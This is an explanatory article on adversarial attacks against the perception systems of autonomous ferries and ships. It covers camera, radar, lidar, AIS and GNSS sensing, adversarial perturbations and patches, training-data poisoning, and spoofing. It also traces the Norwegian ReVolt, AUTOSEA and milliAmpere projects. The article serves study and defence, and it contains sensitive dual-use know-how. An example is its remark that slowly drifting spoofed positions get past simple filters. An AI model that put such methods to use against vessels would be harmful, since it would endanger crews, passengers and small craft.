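# Adversarial attacks on autonomous ferries and other vessels, and on their sensor fusion

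## How an autonomous vessel perceives its surroundings and how it can be deceived

An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat whose navigation software can steer it for some or all of a voyage, with or without crew aboard. Examples include small harbour ferries such as the GreenHopper in Aalborg, Denmark, container ships such as Norway's Yara Birkeland, and uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which carry nobody. All of them depend on a perception system, the sensors and software that detect, classify and track objects around the vessel. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to cause errors in that system. The attacker may change the scene in front of the sensors, send them false signals, or tamper with the data used to train the software. The steering may then work as designed and still take the vessel into danger, because it relies on false information about the surroundings.

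### The lookout and who keeps it

An autonomous vessel's perception system has to meet Rule 5 of the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREG), which obliges every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", well enough for a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision. *Rule 5*, a study guide to the regulations, lists radar and AIS (automatic identification system), the radio transponder by which ships report their identity, position and course, among those means. According to the guide, such aids support human appraisal but do not replace it. When nobody is on the bridge, an operator ashore or the software itself has to make that appraisal. The duty also covers hearing, and Thombre and colleagues accordingly include microphones among the sensors they review in *Sensors and AI Techniques for Situational Awareness in Autonomous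 Ships*.

Rules 11 to 18 of COLREG, which determine which vessel gives way, apply only while vessels are in sight of one another, meaning that one can observe the other visually. Rule 19 governs encounters in fog and other restricted visibility. The rules were written before anyone had to ask whether a camera and a neural network can observe a vessel visually, but they still apply to autonomous vessels. The International Maritime Organization (IMO)'s *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a non-mandatory code for cargo ships, says that ships under it should comply with COLREG.

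IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, earlier sorted autonomous ships into four degrees, still listed on its web page *Autonomous shipping*. At degree one, seafarers aboard operate the ship with some automated help. At degree two, people at another location control the ship, but seafarers remain aboard and can take over. At degree three, the ship is controlled remotely with no seafarers aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself. IMO's wording for degree four does not mention crew, but *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) paraphrases it as "uncrewed and fully autonomous".

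The 2026 code no longer classifies ships by these degrees. Shahbakhsh (2026) argues in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* that one function of a ship may be autonomous while an operator ashore runs another and a third still needs people aboard, and that this arrangement can change mid-voyage. The degrees are still useful for asking who could notice that the vessel's picture of its surroundings is false. An officer at degree one can look out of the window. An operator at degree three sees mostly what the vessel's sensors send ashore, so a deception that fools the software may also reach the operator's screen. At degree four there may be nobody watching.

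### What each sensor measures and misses

A daylight camera records colour, texture and contrast, which makes it the best sensor for telling one kind of object from another. According to Driving Vision News' *Camera-Radar-Sonic-Lidar* (2021), an automotive trade article, its main limits are that it needs adequate light and good weather, and that a single camera cannot measure distance. The distance at which it can identify an object depends on how large the object appears. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 2,000 pixels, each pixel covers about a metre at two kilometres. A 100-metre ship then spans about ninety pixels, while a five-metre kayak seen side-on spans four or five. At 200 metres, the same kayak spans more than forty.

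An infrared camera registers heat, so it works in the dark. Long-wave infrared is among the most widespread technologies for night vision at sea, according to Germany's maritime agency BSH. The picture lacks colour and usually shows less detail than a daylight camera's, and an object at the same temperature as the surrounding water barely stands out. Manufacturers therefore tend to add daylight cameras to help the crew identify objects. Ten of the eleven products with night vision listed in BSH's *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors* include them.

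Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. The delay gives range, the direction of the antenna gives bearing, and the shift in frequency gives relative speed. Ponzini (2026), in the Genoa doctoral thesis *Studies on Perceptive Systems for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, calls radar a cornerstone of navigation because it works in fog, rain and darkness, and at long range. That range is tens of kilometres for a large ship and a high antenna. Waves also return echoes, known as sea clutter, which are a persistent problem. Radar software suppresses clutter by filtering on velocity and by raising the detection threshold where the surroundings are noisy, but both measures make a small, slow object with a weak echo harder to detect. Newer high-resolution radars can pick out floating debris or a person in the water, but Ponzini notes that they cost more, need more computing and have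 a shorter range.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional point cloud precise enough to show the outline of a hull or a quay. Its range is short to medium, typically a few hundred metres at most for units on small craft, so it suits docking and confined waters. Heavy rain, spray and reflections from the water surface degrade its measurements.

Unlike all of these sensors, AIS relies on what other ships broadcast about themselves over VHF radio, commonly from tens of kilometres away, rather than on measurement. The method depends on cooperation, as Ponzini points out, and crews can switch off their transponders or transmit false data.

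GNSS, the family of satellite navigation systems that includes GPS, gives a vessel its own position but detects no other objects. Dimitrios Dagdilelis, in *The navigation problem sensor fusion has to solve*, a problem statement from the project behind the GreenHopper, therefore divides awareness at sea into the ship's own position and timing, and perception. Perception still depends on position when AIS contacts are combined with other sensor data, because AIS contacts arrive as latitude and longitude, while radar, lidar and cameras locate objects relative to the hull. If GNSS gives a false position for the vessel, every AIS contact shifts relative to the radar echo of the same object.

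A kayak shows why the mix of sensors matters. It carries no AIS. Radar does not register small wooden or fibreglass craft unless they carry a reflector, according to Laser Focus World's *Eyes of a ship, part 2*, and it also has a blind spot. Lidar can find even very small objects, according to an engineer at the autonomy supplier Sea Machines, but it has a shorter range than cameras or radar and so may detect the kayak late. When the vessel should begin a gentle turn, lidar may not yet return enough points, and the camera may be the only sensor with usable evidence that a person is there. BSH notes more generally that a system receiving only AIS or radar data detects only obstacles that have a working transmitter or exceed a certain size. An attack on the camera alone therefore matters far more for the kayak than for a container ship that three other sensors also detect.

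### From an image to boxes, classes and scores

A colour camera produces a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural detector turns this grid into a short list of objects through a long chain of arithmetic. Early layers of the network respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. Near the end, the network proposes many overlapping rectangular boxes. Each has four numbers for its position and size, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class the network was trained to detect, such as ship or buoy. The software discards every box whose highest score is below a threshold. If several of the remaining boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. The final output is a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score.

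The network's weights, millions of adjustable numbers set during training, determine what each layer responds to. People first draw and label boxes around objects in thousands of images. A training program then repeatedly runs the network on these images, computes a loss (a single number for how far the output is from the labels) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network learns whatever regularities reduce the loss, and these need not be the ones a sailor would use. They also depend heavily on which images were collected. BSH reports that in 2023 there were no sufficiently comprehensive annotated datasets for buoys, obstacles or navigation aids, and Ponzini describes marine datasets as often narrow and lacking the variety of real seas.

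The confidence score measures how strongly the image activates the features that the network associates with a class, and a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that the label is right nine times in ten. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a kayak scores 0.62 in one frame and 0.41 in the next. The detector reports no kayak in the second frame, and the rest of the navigation software gets no indication that it nearly did. Lowering the threshold would keep the kayak but also produce more false detections from wave crests. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, consider confidence a poor guide for security because it reveals little about whether an attack is under way.

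A tracker takes the boxes from successive frames and keeps a track for each object, which is a running estimate of its position and velocity. Many trackers also estimate an existence probability, the probability that the track corresponds to a real object. Sensor fusion combines the data from several sensors into one picture, which the collision-avoidance software uses to plan the vessel's course.

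### Ways of deceiving the system

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights and leaving the images alone. An attacker can turn this round, leaving the weights alone and changing the image until the loss rises. The resulting change is an adversarial perturbation, and the usual definition is an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

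Here *x* is the original image, δ the change, *f* the network with its weights θ, *y* the correct answer and *L* the loss. The attacker looks for the change that maximises the loss while its size is at most ε. The value of *p* determines how size is measured. With *p* = ∞, no single pixel value may change by more than ε, which is the common choice for changes that people should not notice. With *p* = 2, ε limits the overall magnitude of the change, and with *p* = 0 it limits how many values may change. An attacker who wants a particular error, such as a ship classified as a buoy, instead minimises the loss computed for that wrong answer.

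A change too faint to see can matter because an image has so many pixels. To a first approximation, each tiny change moves the loss slightly, and the attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up. For a million inputs of equal influence, coordinated changes have about a thousand times the effect of random noise of the same strength, because random changes mostly cancel out. Walter and colleagues' 2025 paper traces adversarial attacks from early ones on spam filters to methods that perturb an image in one step or in many, and to one that alters a single pixel.

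To use such a perturbation at sea, an attacker has to write altered pixel values into the data between the camera and the network, which requires access to the vessel's computers or its data link. An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern, confined to part of the scene, that an attacker computes to make a detector err. Its area is limited, but it can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. A printed patch requires no access to the vessel's systems, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Walter and colleagues (2023) stress that shifting light, reflections and other vessels strongly affect how well attacks work at sea, so success on a stored image is weak evidence of success on the water.

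Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model makes errors, perhaps only on certain inputs. The shortage of marine datasets probably makes this problem worse, because several developers may train on the same few collections.

Spoofing and jamming need no neural network. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver or sensor accepts as real, such as counterfeit satellite signals or AIS messages from a ship that does not exist. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that receivers cannot pick it up. A jammed receiver usually reports a loss of signal, whereas a spoofed one keeps giving plausible readings. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes VDES, a successor to AIS that adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. According to *IMO MSC 111* (2026) by the classification society DNV, the rules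 allowing VDES take effect on 1 January 2028, and carrying it will remain voluntary.

What an attacker can do also depends on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute directly which changes to the input raise the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker must work from the model's outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that what fools it also fools the original. Walter and colleagues (2023) also describe extraction attacks, which don't deceive a vessel themselves but steal a model and so make white-box methods possible. Knowing the model is different from having access to the scene. An attacker with a full copy of the detector still needs to get a pattern in front of the camera, while someone with a radio transmitter can send false AIS messages without knowing anything about the software.

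### What a false picture could make a vessel do

An attack on the perception of other objects can have three outcomes. The first is suppression, in which the system fails to report a real object. If the system has no track for a kayak, for example, the planner does not try to avoid it and the vessel holds its course and speed. Suppression is the most dangerous outcome for people outside the vessel and the hardest for the system to notice. The MASS Code provides for a predefined fallback state that a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits, but an undetected kayak gives the software no sign that anything is wrong.

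A false contact is an object that the system reports where there is none. The vessel may slow down, stop or turn to avoid it. In open water, this causes a delay. In a narrow channel, the turn can take the vessel towards a bank or another vessel. An attacker who makes a false contact keep reappearing off a ferry berth could hold up the service for as long as they like.

In a relabelling attack, the system still detects the object but classifies it wrongly. This matters at sea because the duty to give way depends on the type of vessel. A power-driven vessel must normally keep clear of a sailing vessel, so software that mistakes a yacht for a motorboat may assign the duty to the yacht and keep its own vessel on the same course and speed. If it mistakes a kayak for a buoy, it may plan its route as though the kayak will stay where it is.

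False satellite positions fall outside this scheme because they corrupt the vessel's estimate of its own position. The vessel will probably leave its intended track while its display shows it on course. All these consequences follow from how such systems work, and how likely they are on a given vessel depends on its other sensors, its speed and who is supervising it.

### Attack and ordinary failure

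Most failures to detect a boat will not be caused by an attack. Low sun can saturate a camera, spray can scatter lidar pulses, and fog can hide a hull. A detector may also give a low score to a boat unlike any in its training images, such as a rowing boat under a tarpaulin. The planner receives the same input in these cases as it would in a suppression attack, and an investigator with only the list of detections could hardly tell them apart.

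Errors caused by glare and fog arise differently from those caused by an attacker, so engineers have to guard against them differently. A crew can observe glare and fog, and enough trials in similar weather give a usable estimate of how often the detector fails. An attacker selects an input because it causes failure, and can choose the place and time, including a foggy morning when the vessel already relies mostly on radar and AIS. A detector that misses one boat in five hundred in sea trials may miss the same boat every time if that boat carries an effective adversarial patch. Good performance in bad weather is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack, and testers have to look for the two weaknesses separately.

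## DNV's ReVolt and the first camera systems, 2013 to 2019

In 2014 the classification society DNV, then called DNV GL, presented ReVolt, a design for an uncrewed, battery-powered cargo ship for the Norwegian coast. Nobody built the ship, but a three-metre model sailed in Trondheim harbour for years, and students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) used it to test positioning, steering and eventually cameras. NTNU and DNV GL also collaborated on AUTOSEA, a research project on combining cameras and lidar with radar. Documents from the two projects show which failures the engineers were preparing for as they built these early perception systems.

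### An uncrewed ship for short routes

DNV GL's engineers based ReVolt's requirements on AIS data from vessels in Norway's economic zone in 2012. Those vessels averaged 8.7 knots, and no leg of the routes that interested the engineers was longer than 100 nautical miles. According to *The Next Revolt* (2014), an article in DNV GL's own magazine, the resulting design was 60.23 metres long and 14.5 metres wide and could carry 100 twenty-foot containers. It would sail at 6 knots and cover 100 nautical miles on a 3,000 kWh battery.

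These figures are consistent in average weather. A hundred nautical miles at 6 knots takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. In *Unmanned Vessels*, a presentation to marine insurers, Tvete (2015) put the power needed in average weather at 132 kW, which comes to 2,200 kWh for the trip. He estimated that the ship would need a 2,300 kWh battery in average weather, but 5,500 kWh with bad weather included. On rough days, a ship with the published battery would have had to make shorter trips or stay in port.

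The argument for removing the crew was safety. DNV GL counted about 900 deaths a year in shipping, with a fatality rate 90 per cent higher than in comparable industries on land, and cited studies that attribute as many as 85 per cent of accidents to human error. *ReVolt*, DNV GL's launch statement, says that uncrewed vessels "take this factor out of the equation". That is an overstatement, because people ashore still choose the training images and set the detection thresholds, and can make some of the errors there. Accident statistics also leave out the times an officer noticed something odd and prevented a collision.

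The 2014 article covered perception in one short paragraph. The company wrote that electronic charts, GPS, radar, cameras and lidar could together give the ship complete awareness of its surroundings, and that all the necessary technology was available off the shelf. The sensors were, but software that could reliably turn their data into a list of boats was not, and a few years later DNV's own project leader named it as the biggest remaining challenge.

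### Why a classification society built a model

DNV is a classification society, which writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them. It needed to find out how autonomous ships would work, what it should require of them and how to test them. It had no plans to sell such ships, as Tom Arne Pedersen, a principal researcher there, explains in DNV's *Autonomous ships are coming*, an interview from a few years after the launch. To write its later rules, DNV had to know something about how these systems fail, and it could learn this cheaply with a small boat in a harbour.

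DNV GL described the model in 2014 as already built, but Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *ReVolt*, a 2020 account of the student programme, dates it to 2016. The hull was probably built by 2014, and the version that students used may have been finished in 2016.

At first the model had sensors only for its own position and motion, so it could not perceive anything around it. It also had no link for sending data ashore, according to a call for students to work on it (Autosea, 2017). In *Development of a Dynamic Positioning System for the ReVolt Model Ship*, Alfheim and Muggerud (2017) used those sensors to make the model hold its position and manoeuvre slowly, partly as preparation for an autonomous ferry in Trondheim. During tests in the harbour, some of the satellite positions they recorded were as far away as Eastern Europe and the Equator. They added a filter for such "wild points" to the navigation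 system.

A filter of this kind discards any position too far from where the vessel could be, so it easily catches a jump of thousands of kilometres. It would do little against a false position that drifted away from the true one by a few centimetres a second. The students had no reason to expect such slow drift from a faulty receiver, but a careful spoofer would try to produce something like it.

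Students tested new software on the ship's digital twin, a computer model of the vessel and its systems, before trying it on the water. Work for the NTNU thesis *Digital Twin Development* (2018) added 4G equipment and speed sensors on the stern motors. Testing for another thesis, *Remote Control and Path Following for the ReVolt Model Ship*, moved from the simulator to the Dora 1 harbour basin in Trondheim.

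### The case for cameras

The AUTOSEA research project began in 2015. NTNU's Department of Engineering Cybernetics led it, the Research Council of Norway funded it, and DNV GL, Kongsberg Maritime and the Trondheim company Maritime Robotics were the industrial partners. According to Kongsberg Maritime's *New research project to investigate sensor fusion and collision avoidance*, the partners wanted to add cameras, infrared and lidar to conventional radar to improve detection of small objects and coverage close to the vessel.

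*Towards Unmanned Ships*, a DNV GL presentation by Bertram from about 2014, lists several weaknesses of radar. It has trouble with plastic, wood and ice, and it cannot tell what type of ship it has found, which COLREG requires a vessel to know. Bertram's possible remedies included lidar, transponders, a person ashore looking through a camera, and changing the regulations. He traced expert systems for collision avoidance back to a Japanese prototype of 1989. Software that could recommend an evasive turn had therefore existed for about 25 years, but it lacked a reliable account of the surroundings when no human was keeping lookout.

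Autosea's *Visual detection and tracking*, a thesis proposal from November 2015, started from the lookout rule, which requires human navigators to use their eyes as well as radar. Cameras were therefore an obvious candidate to replace those eyes on a vessel without navigators. Computer vision was already having success in experimental cars and on the Mars rover Curiosity. The proposal also listed the difficulties: waves hide small objects, a hull can be hard to separate from the waterline, and distant boats may be impossible to detect. It suggested that infrared images might be easier to work with because other vessels and the water differ in temperature.

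Autosit, a related NTNU project on situational awareness, described radar as the only reliable sensor for covering several kilometres of open sea. Lidar and cameras were to supplement it at shorter range, above all in crowded harbours, where there is little room for error.

The AUTOSEA partners expected that the technology would succeed only if they could "resolve conflicts between sensors" and support decisions in ambiguous situations. Suppose radar detects something 150 metres ahead and the camera does not. It may be a wave crest, or it may be a low grey boat that scored just below the camera detector's threshold. If the software acts on every radar contact, the vessel will brake for waves, but if it waits until both sensors agree, it may run down a boat that only one of them can detect. Misalignment can also cause conflicts. A camera mounted two degrees off its assumed direction places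 an object at that distance about five metres to one side, and the software may then count one boat as two.

An attacker who deceives one sensor can hide a boat from the software if it requires the sensors to agree, or create a false contact if it accepts a contact from any single sensor. AUTOSEA's plans for system architecture included the "handling of erroneous data", with ideas borrowed from cars and aircraft, but the partners discussed such data as a reliability problem.

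Student projects then studied sensors in pairs. Autosea's *Detection of ships in infrared data* (2017) proposed recording infrared images from Maritime Robotics' test boat Telemetron or from the autonomous ferry prototype, and combining them with data from other sensors. In April 2018, Autosea's *Active-Passive Sensor Fusion* proposed combining a 360-degree camera rig with Telemetron's radar. The student was to compare measurement-level fusion, in which one tracker receives the detections from every sensor, with track-level fusion, in which each sensor has its own tracker and the software merges the finished tracks. The choice affects security as well as accuracy. Separate trackers record what each sensor detected on its own, which makes disagreements easier to spot afterwards, whereas a joint tracker can combine weak evidence from two sensors to detect an object that neither would have reported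 alone.

### The camera and lidar on ReVolt

In spring 2019 the ReVolt team fitted the model with a Velodyne Puck lidar and a Ladybug camera, which combines the views of several lenses into one 360-degree image. Autosit's *Sensor fusion for ReVolt*, a thesis proposal written that spring, describes the planned processing, from the two sensors to the commands for the thrusters, which turn to steer the vessel.

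In the first step, a convolutional neural network would draw boxes around vessels in the camera image. In a 360-degree image, the horizontal position of a box gives the vessel's bearing. If the image is 8,000 pixels wide and one edge corresponds to dead ahead, a box centred 2,000 pixels from that edge lies at 90 degrees. The box does not show how far away the vessel is.

Lidar supplies the distance. A clustering algorithm groups laser returns that lie close together and treats each group as one object, with a range and a bearing but no class. This method can miss small craft. The Puck has sixteen laser beams spaced two degrees apart vertically, so at 50 metres neighbouring beams are about 1.75 metres apart in height. A kayak can fit between two beams, or reflect only one, producing a few points that the algorithm may discard as noise.

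A tracker would then match boxes and clusters and follow each object over time. The student working on this step was extending a tracking system that Erik Wilthil of NTNU had described in 2017, so that it could use several sensors. The last step was a collision-avoidance program that used model predictive control. The controller simulates possible manoeuvres over the next few minutes, gives each a penalty that rises with the risk of collision, carries out the beginning of the one with the lowest penalty, and then recalculates. If a kayak is missing from the tracker's list, the controller adds no penalty for a course straight through it.

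The ReVolt team had a working version of the controller in 2018, but by April 2019 it had never run with sensor fusion as its input. The next student was to connect the two and, ideally, test the complete loop on the water in April or May 2020. Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports that students ran benchmark tests and collected data on the boat in the summer of 2020, but it gives no result from a closed-loop trial. The work up to 2019 therefore shows how the engineers planned to use ReVolt's cameras and lidar, but not how the vessel would steer in response to what they detected.

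AUTOSEA used larger boats. NTNU's *Autosea* reports full-scale demonstrations of complete collision-avoidance systems on autonomous and semi-autonomous vessels in the Trondheimsfjord and the Netherlands. These trials show that the avoidance software worked on the water, but the university's summary does not specify which sensors supplied the contacts, so it is unclear how much the systems depended on cameras.

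### What the detectors got wrong

NTNU students had been training ship detectors for several years by then. For *Visual Detection of Maritime Vessels*, Tangstad (2017) trained several networks on large general collections of ship and boat pictures and a smaller set made for the thesis. Autosit (2019) cites this thesis and two later ones, Vegard Kamsvåg's from 2018 on fusing camera and lidar for autonomous surface vehicles, and Grini's from 2019 on systematic training and testing of ship detectors. Kamsvåg later joined DNV GL and helped supervise the ReVolt work.

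Edmund Brekke, who led AUTOSEA's research on sensor fusion, and his colleague Øystein Kaarstad Helgesen later summarized the experience with such networks in *Improved ship detection in camera video*, an Autoferry thesis proposal that cites Grini. The detectors had mistaken buildings for ships and missed boats that were hard to distinguish from the background. Missed boats were a particular problem in infrared images, contrary to what had been hoped in 2015. The proposal gives no error rates.

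They trace the mistakes to how the networks work. A network performs poorly on objects that differ too much from its training data, and its internal workings make these failures hard to predict. It also processes each image separately, so it ignores motion. A kayak that is barely visible in any one frame may become obvious over twenty frames because it moves differently from the waves. The two supervisors therefore proposed detectors that work on video, and others that merge camera and lidar data before detecting objects.

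A detector's recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If 100 boats are present and a detector reports 120 objects, of which 90 are boats, its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. It is easy to raise one at the expense of the other. The NTNU thesis *Unsupervised Object Detection in Images from Maritime Environments* describes a network that learns what ordinary sea looks like and flags whatever does not fit. At its best it found every object, but it also produced many false positives because waves stand out from the water around them.

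Small boats are even harder to find in infrared, because infrared cameras usually have fewer pixels. In an infrared image that covers 60 degrees with 640 pixels, a five-metre boat seen side-on at 200 metres spans about 15 pixels, roughly a third of what it would span in a 2,000-pixel daylight image of the same view. A narrower view would extend the range, but the vessel would then need more cameras to see all round. *Maritime Object Detection in LWIR-images using Deep Learning methods with Data Augmentation* (2021), a later NTNU thesis, returned to infrared detection as part of tracking several vessels at once in a harbour.

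*Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking*, an NTNU paper, compared sensor combinations in tests with boats that carried GPS receivers, so the true positions were known. Combining sensors helped with some errors. For example, cameras helped to separate boats that radar had merged into one contact. The choice between radar and lidar seemed to depend on how quickly the system starts a track and how many false tracks it produces. The tests covered only boats that behaved normally and sensors that nobody was interfering with.

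The early Norwegian detectors are hard to compare with those elsewhere. *A Benchmark for Deep Learning Based Object Detection in Maritime Environments* (Moosbauer, König and colleagues, 2019) found that maritime detection, unlike detection for cars, had no sufficiently comprehensive public benchmark, and proposed one based on video from Singapore. Without shared test images, the difference between a recall of 90 per cent in one thesis and 80 per cent in another may come only from different weather or closer boats.

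### Safety questions without an attacker

Safety was a large part of both projects. The 2017 call for ReVolt students included questions about how to get the same map of the world from several sensors, what realistic sensor errors look like and how to simulate them. It also proposed analysing the vessel with STAMP, a method that treats accidents as failures of control and looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system, even when no part has failed. Autosea's *HIL-testing for maritime collision avoidance systems* (2016) had proposed testing different avoidance systems against set requirements in a simulated environment before they went to sea. Pedersen worried about fog and rain, the manual adjustment that sensors still needed, and whether people could understand an autonomous ship's decisions well enough to trust it.

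Security gets only brief mentions in this early work. Tvete's 2015 presentation ends by listing regulation, security and liability as challenges that "must be addressed", but doesn't elaborate. DNV GL's *ReVolt* (2016), a slide presentation, lists "safety and security" as one focus of AAWA, a separate project on uncrewed shipping led by Rolls-Royce, and describes DNV GL's role in it as class requirements and assurance. Only Bertram discussed attackers directly. He compared the fear that any hacker could take over an uncrewed ship with the same fear about online banking, and answered that this happens only in Hollywood films.

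None of these articles, presentations and proposals discusses deliberate deception of the sensors. Autosea's *Sensor fusion and collision avoidance for autonomous surface vehicles* lists 22 thesis topics, none of them on attacks or security, although one is about combining radar with AIS, which can be spoofed. This finding covers only the project documents named here, and the many student theses or the companies' internal work could include such a discussion.

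The omission is understandable. Researchers had described adversarial perturbations of image-recognition networks by the end of 2013, but mostly on stored pictures of everyday objects, and nobody had much to gain from misleading a three-metre model in a harbour basin. Still, the omission limited what the tests could reveal. A simulator of "realistic sensor errors" reproduces only the errors its designers have seen or can imagine, such as a dropped signal or a noisy range measurement. Bertram's answer also concerned someone seizing control of the ship's computers, but a printed pattern on a hull or a false AIS message can mislead the navigation software without anyone taking over a computer aboard.

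## Sensor fusion on the Trondheim ferries, 2017 to 2023

ReVolt was meant to use camera and lidar data to control its thrusters, but published accounts give no result for the complete system. NTNU built such a system on two small passenger ferries, milliAmpere and milliAmpere 2. In December 2022, milliAmpere 2 made several crossings of a canal in Trondheim and stopped for another boat, which it detected using only its cameras. The software on these ferries combines detections from several sensors into one list of boats, and a few missed detections can remove a real boat from that list.

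### The ferries and their sensors

NTNU built milliAmpere in 2017 as a half-scale prototype. The city had planned another bridge over the canal, which would have obstructed boats, and researchers at the university began to explore an autonomous ferry as an alternative. *milliAmpere*, by Brekke, Eide and colleagues, describes a five-metre aluminium boat that can carry six people and normally travels at 3 knots. Its roof carries a radar, a sixteen-beam lidar, five daylight cameras and five infrared cameras. A satellite receiver with two antennas gives the ferry's position and heading, using correction data (a technique called RTK) that typically reduces the position error to a few centimetres.

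The full-scale milliAmpere 2 followed in June 2021. It is 8.65 metres long and carries up to twelve passengers, according to Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023) in *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*. It has one radar, two lidars and eight daylight cameras with wide-angle lenses.

milliAmpere's basic autonomy system used only radar and lidar to detect the moving obstacles that its planner had to avoid. milliAmpere 2 also relied on them when it carried passengers in autumn 2022. A pattern that hid a boat from the cameras would therefore not have changed how either ferry steered in this configuration, but it could have in the later camera-only trial.

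### From raw data to positions on the water

In the canal, most radar echoes and lidar returns come from buildings and floating piers. The software uses the ferry's position and heading to place each return on a map from Norway's mapping authority, and discards those that fall on land. It then groups the remaining points by single-linkage clustering, which joins any two points closer than a set distance, so a chain of close neighbours forms one group. Each group becomes one detection, with an outline and a centre point. Two kayaks paddling close together can therefore be detected as one object.

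On milliAmpere 2, the filter that discards land also covers the floating docks, because tracking every moored boat could overload the computers. A boat that leaves its berth can't become a track until it is clear of the masked strip. The filter also depends on the ferry's estimate of its own position, as Brekke and colleagues point out. If that estimate is ten metres off, the mask is too, and the software may discard real boats along one bank and report parts of the other bank as obstacles.

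The software restores the colours of each camera image, corrects the lens distortion and passes the image to YOLOv4, a neural detector whose classes include motorboat, kayak and sailing boat. To get a distance as well as a bearing from a single camera, the software assumes that the boat floats on a flat sea at a known level, and calculates where the line of sight to the bottom of the detector's bounding box meets the water. Engineers call this georeferencing. The land filter can then use the boat's position to remove moored boats from the camera data as well.

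### Measuring distance with a low camera

Suppose the camera is at height *h* above the water and the boat's waterline appears at an angle α below the horizon. At short range the curvature of the earth hardly matters, so the distance *R* follows from a right-angled triangle:

$$R=\frac{h}{\tan\alpha}\approx\frac{h}{\alpha}$$

The approximation holds for small angles measured in radians. With a camera 3 metres up, a boat 100 metres away appears 0.03 radian below the horizon. An error of 0.001 radian, about a seventeenth of a degree, puts the boat somewhere between 97 and 103 metres. At 300 metres the angle is only 0.01 radian, and the same error gives anything from 273 to 333 metres. The range error grows roughly with the square of the distance:

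$$\Delta R\approx\frac{R^2}{h}\,\Delta\alpha$$

Doubling the camera's height halves the error. With the camera at 6 metres, the interval for a boat 300 metres away shrinks to between 286 and 316 metres. By contrast, a bearing error of 0.001 radian shifts the boat's estimated position sideways by only 30 centimetres at that distance. A single camera detection therefore places a distant boat in a long, thin strip of water that points towards the camera.

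The resolution of real cameras makes such errors likely. In *Low Altitude Georeferencing for Imaging Sensors in Maritime Tracking*, Helgesen, Brekke and colleagues used a daylight camera with 1,280 pixels across a 24-degree view, so 0.001 radian corresponds to about three pixels. Their infrared camera had 320 pixels across nearly the same view, so an error of one pixel exceeds 0.001 radian. A detector's boxes rarely fit a hull to the exact pixel. The researchers therefore added a step that estimates where the hull meets the water by fitting a straight line to sharp changes in brightness inside the box. Small pixel errors could still shift a boat's estimated position by tens of metres.

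The engineers also specified the uncertainty of each detection in pixels and converted it into metres on the water, so that the tracker gives a distant camera detection little weight for range and much more for bearing. Setting the uncertainty too low makes the estimated position jump with every detection, while setting it too high makes the tracker slow to react when a boat turns.

The tilt of the hull also affects how far away objects appear. An uncorrected pitch of one degree would make a boat 100 metres away appear about 63 or 239 metres away, depending on the direction of the tilt. Sensors on the ferry measure its orientation so that the software can correct for this.

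An attacker could exploit the same geometry without hiding anything. Moving the lower edge of a bounding box by three pixels would shift the estimated position of a boat 300 metres away by about 30 metres. This follows from the formula, but the Trondheim trials did not test it.

### Three levels of fusion

Engineers can combine sensor data at different stages of processing. Low-level fusion combines raw or nearly raw data, such as camera pixels and lidar points, before software detects objects in it. Intermediate-level fusion, which AUTOSEA's proposals call measurement-level fusion, uses one tracker for all the detections. High-level fusion, or track-level fusion, merges finished tracks. Authors use these terms somewhat differently. The research that Brekke and colleagues describe concentrated on measurement-level fusion.

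The level of fusion determines what information is left when the system combines its sensor data. Suppose a kayak scores just below the camera detector's threshold, while the lidar returns three points from the same spot. A low-level system could combine the two weak signals and report a kayak. In an intermediate-level system, the camera detector discards its box before fusion, so the tracker receives nothing from the camera and perhaps nothing from the lidar either. A successful suppression attack on the camera has the same effect.

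Fusion can also combine data from sensors of the same type. A boat that lies partly in one camera's view and partly in its neighbour's produces two bounding boxes, one around the bow and one around the stern. milliAmpere 2 converts the lower edge of each box into a line of points on the water and clusters the points from all eight cameras, so the tracker receives one detection near the middle of the boat.

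Later designs use the sensors for different tasks. *Visual Lidar Recursive Online Tracker (ViLiROT) for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (Hilmarsen, Dalhaug and colleagues, 2025) takes positions from lidar and uses the camera mainly to decide which detection belongs to which track. It also filters out objects that do not move in the image, to reduce false tracks. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) separates mapping from tracking so that the tracker can work without the camera in bad weather. Deceiving the camera probably matters less in that design than in one that needs a camera detection to maintain a track.

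### Matching detections to tracks

A tracker has to match detections to boats and separate out those that come from waves, birds or reflections. The ferries use a method called integrated probabilistic data association (IPDA), which Musicki, Evans and Stankovic introduced in the early 1990s. For each track it stores an estimated position and velocity, the uncertainty of both, and an existence probability.

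The tracker first predicts where the boat should be now. milliAmpere 2's motion model assumes that other boats keep a constant velocity, apart from some random acceleration. The tracker also slightly lowers the probability that the boat exists, because it may have left the area since the last scan. The tracker then considers only the detections inside a gate, which is a region around the predicted position.

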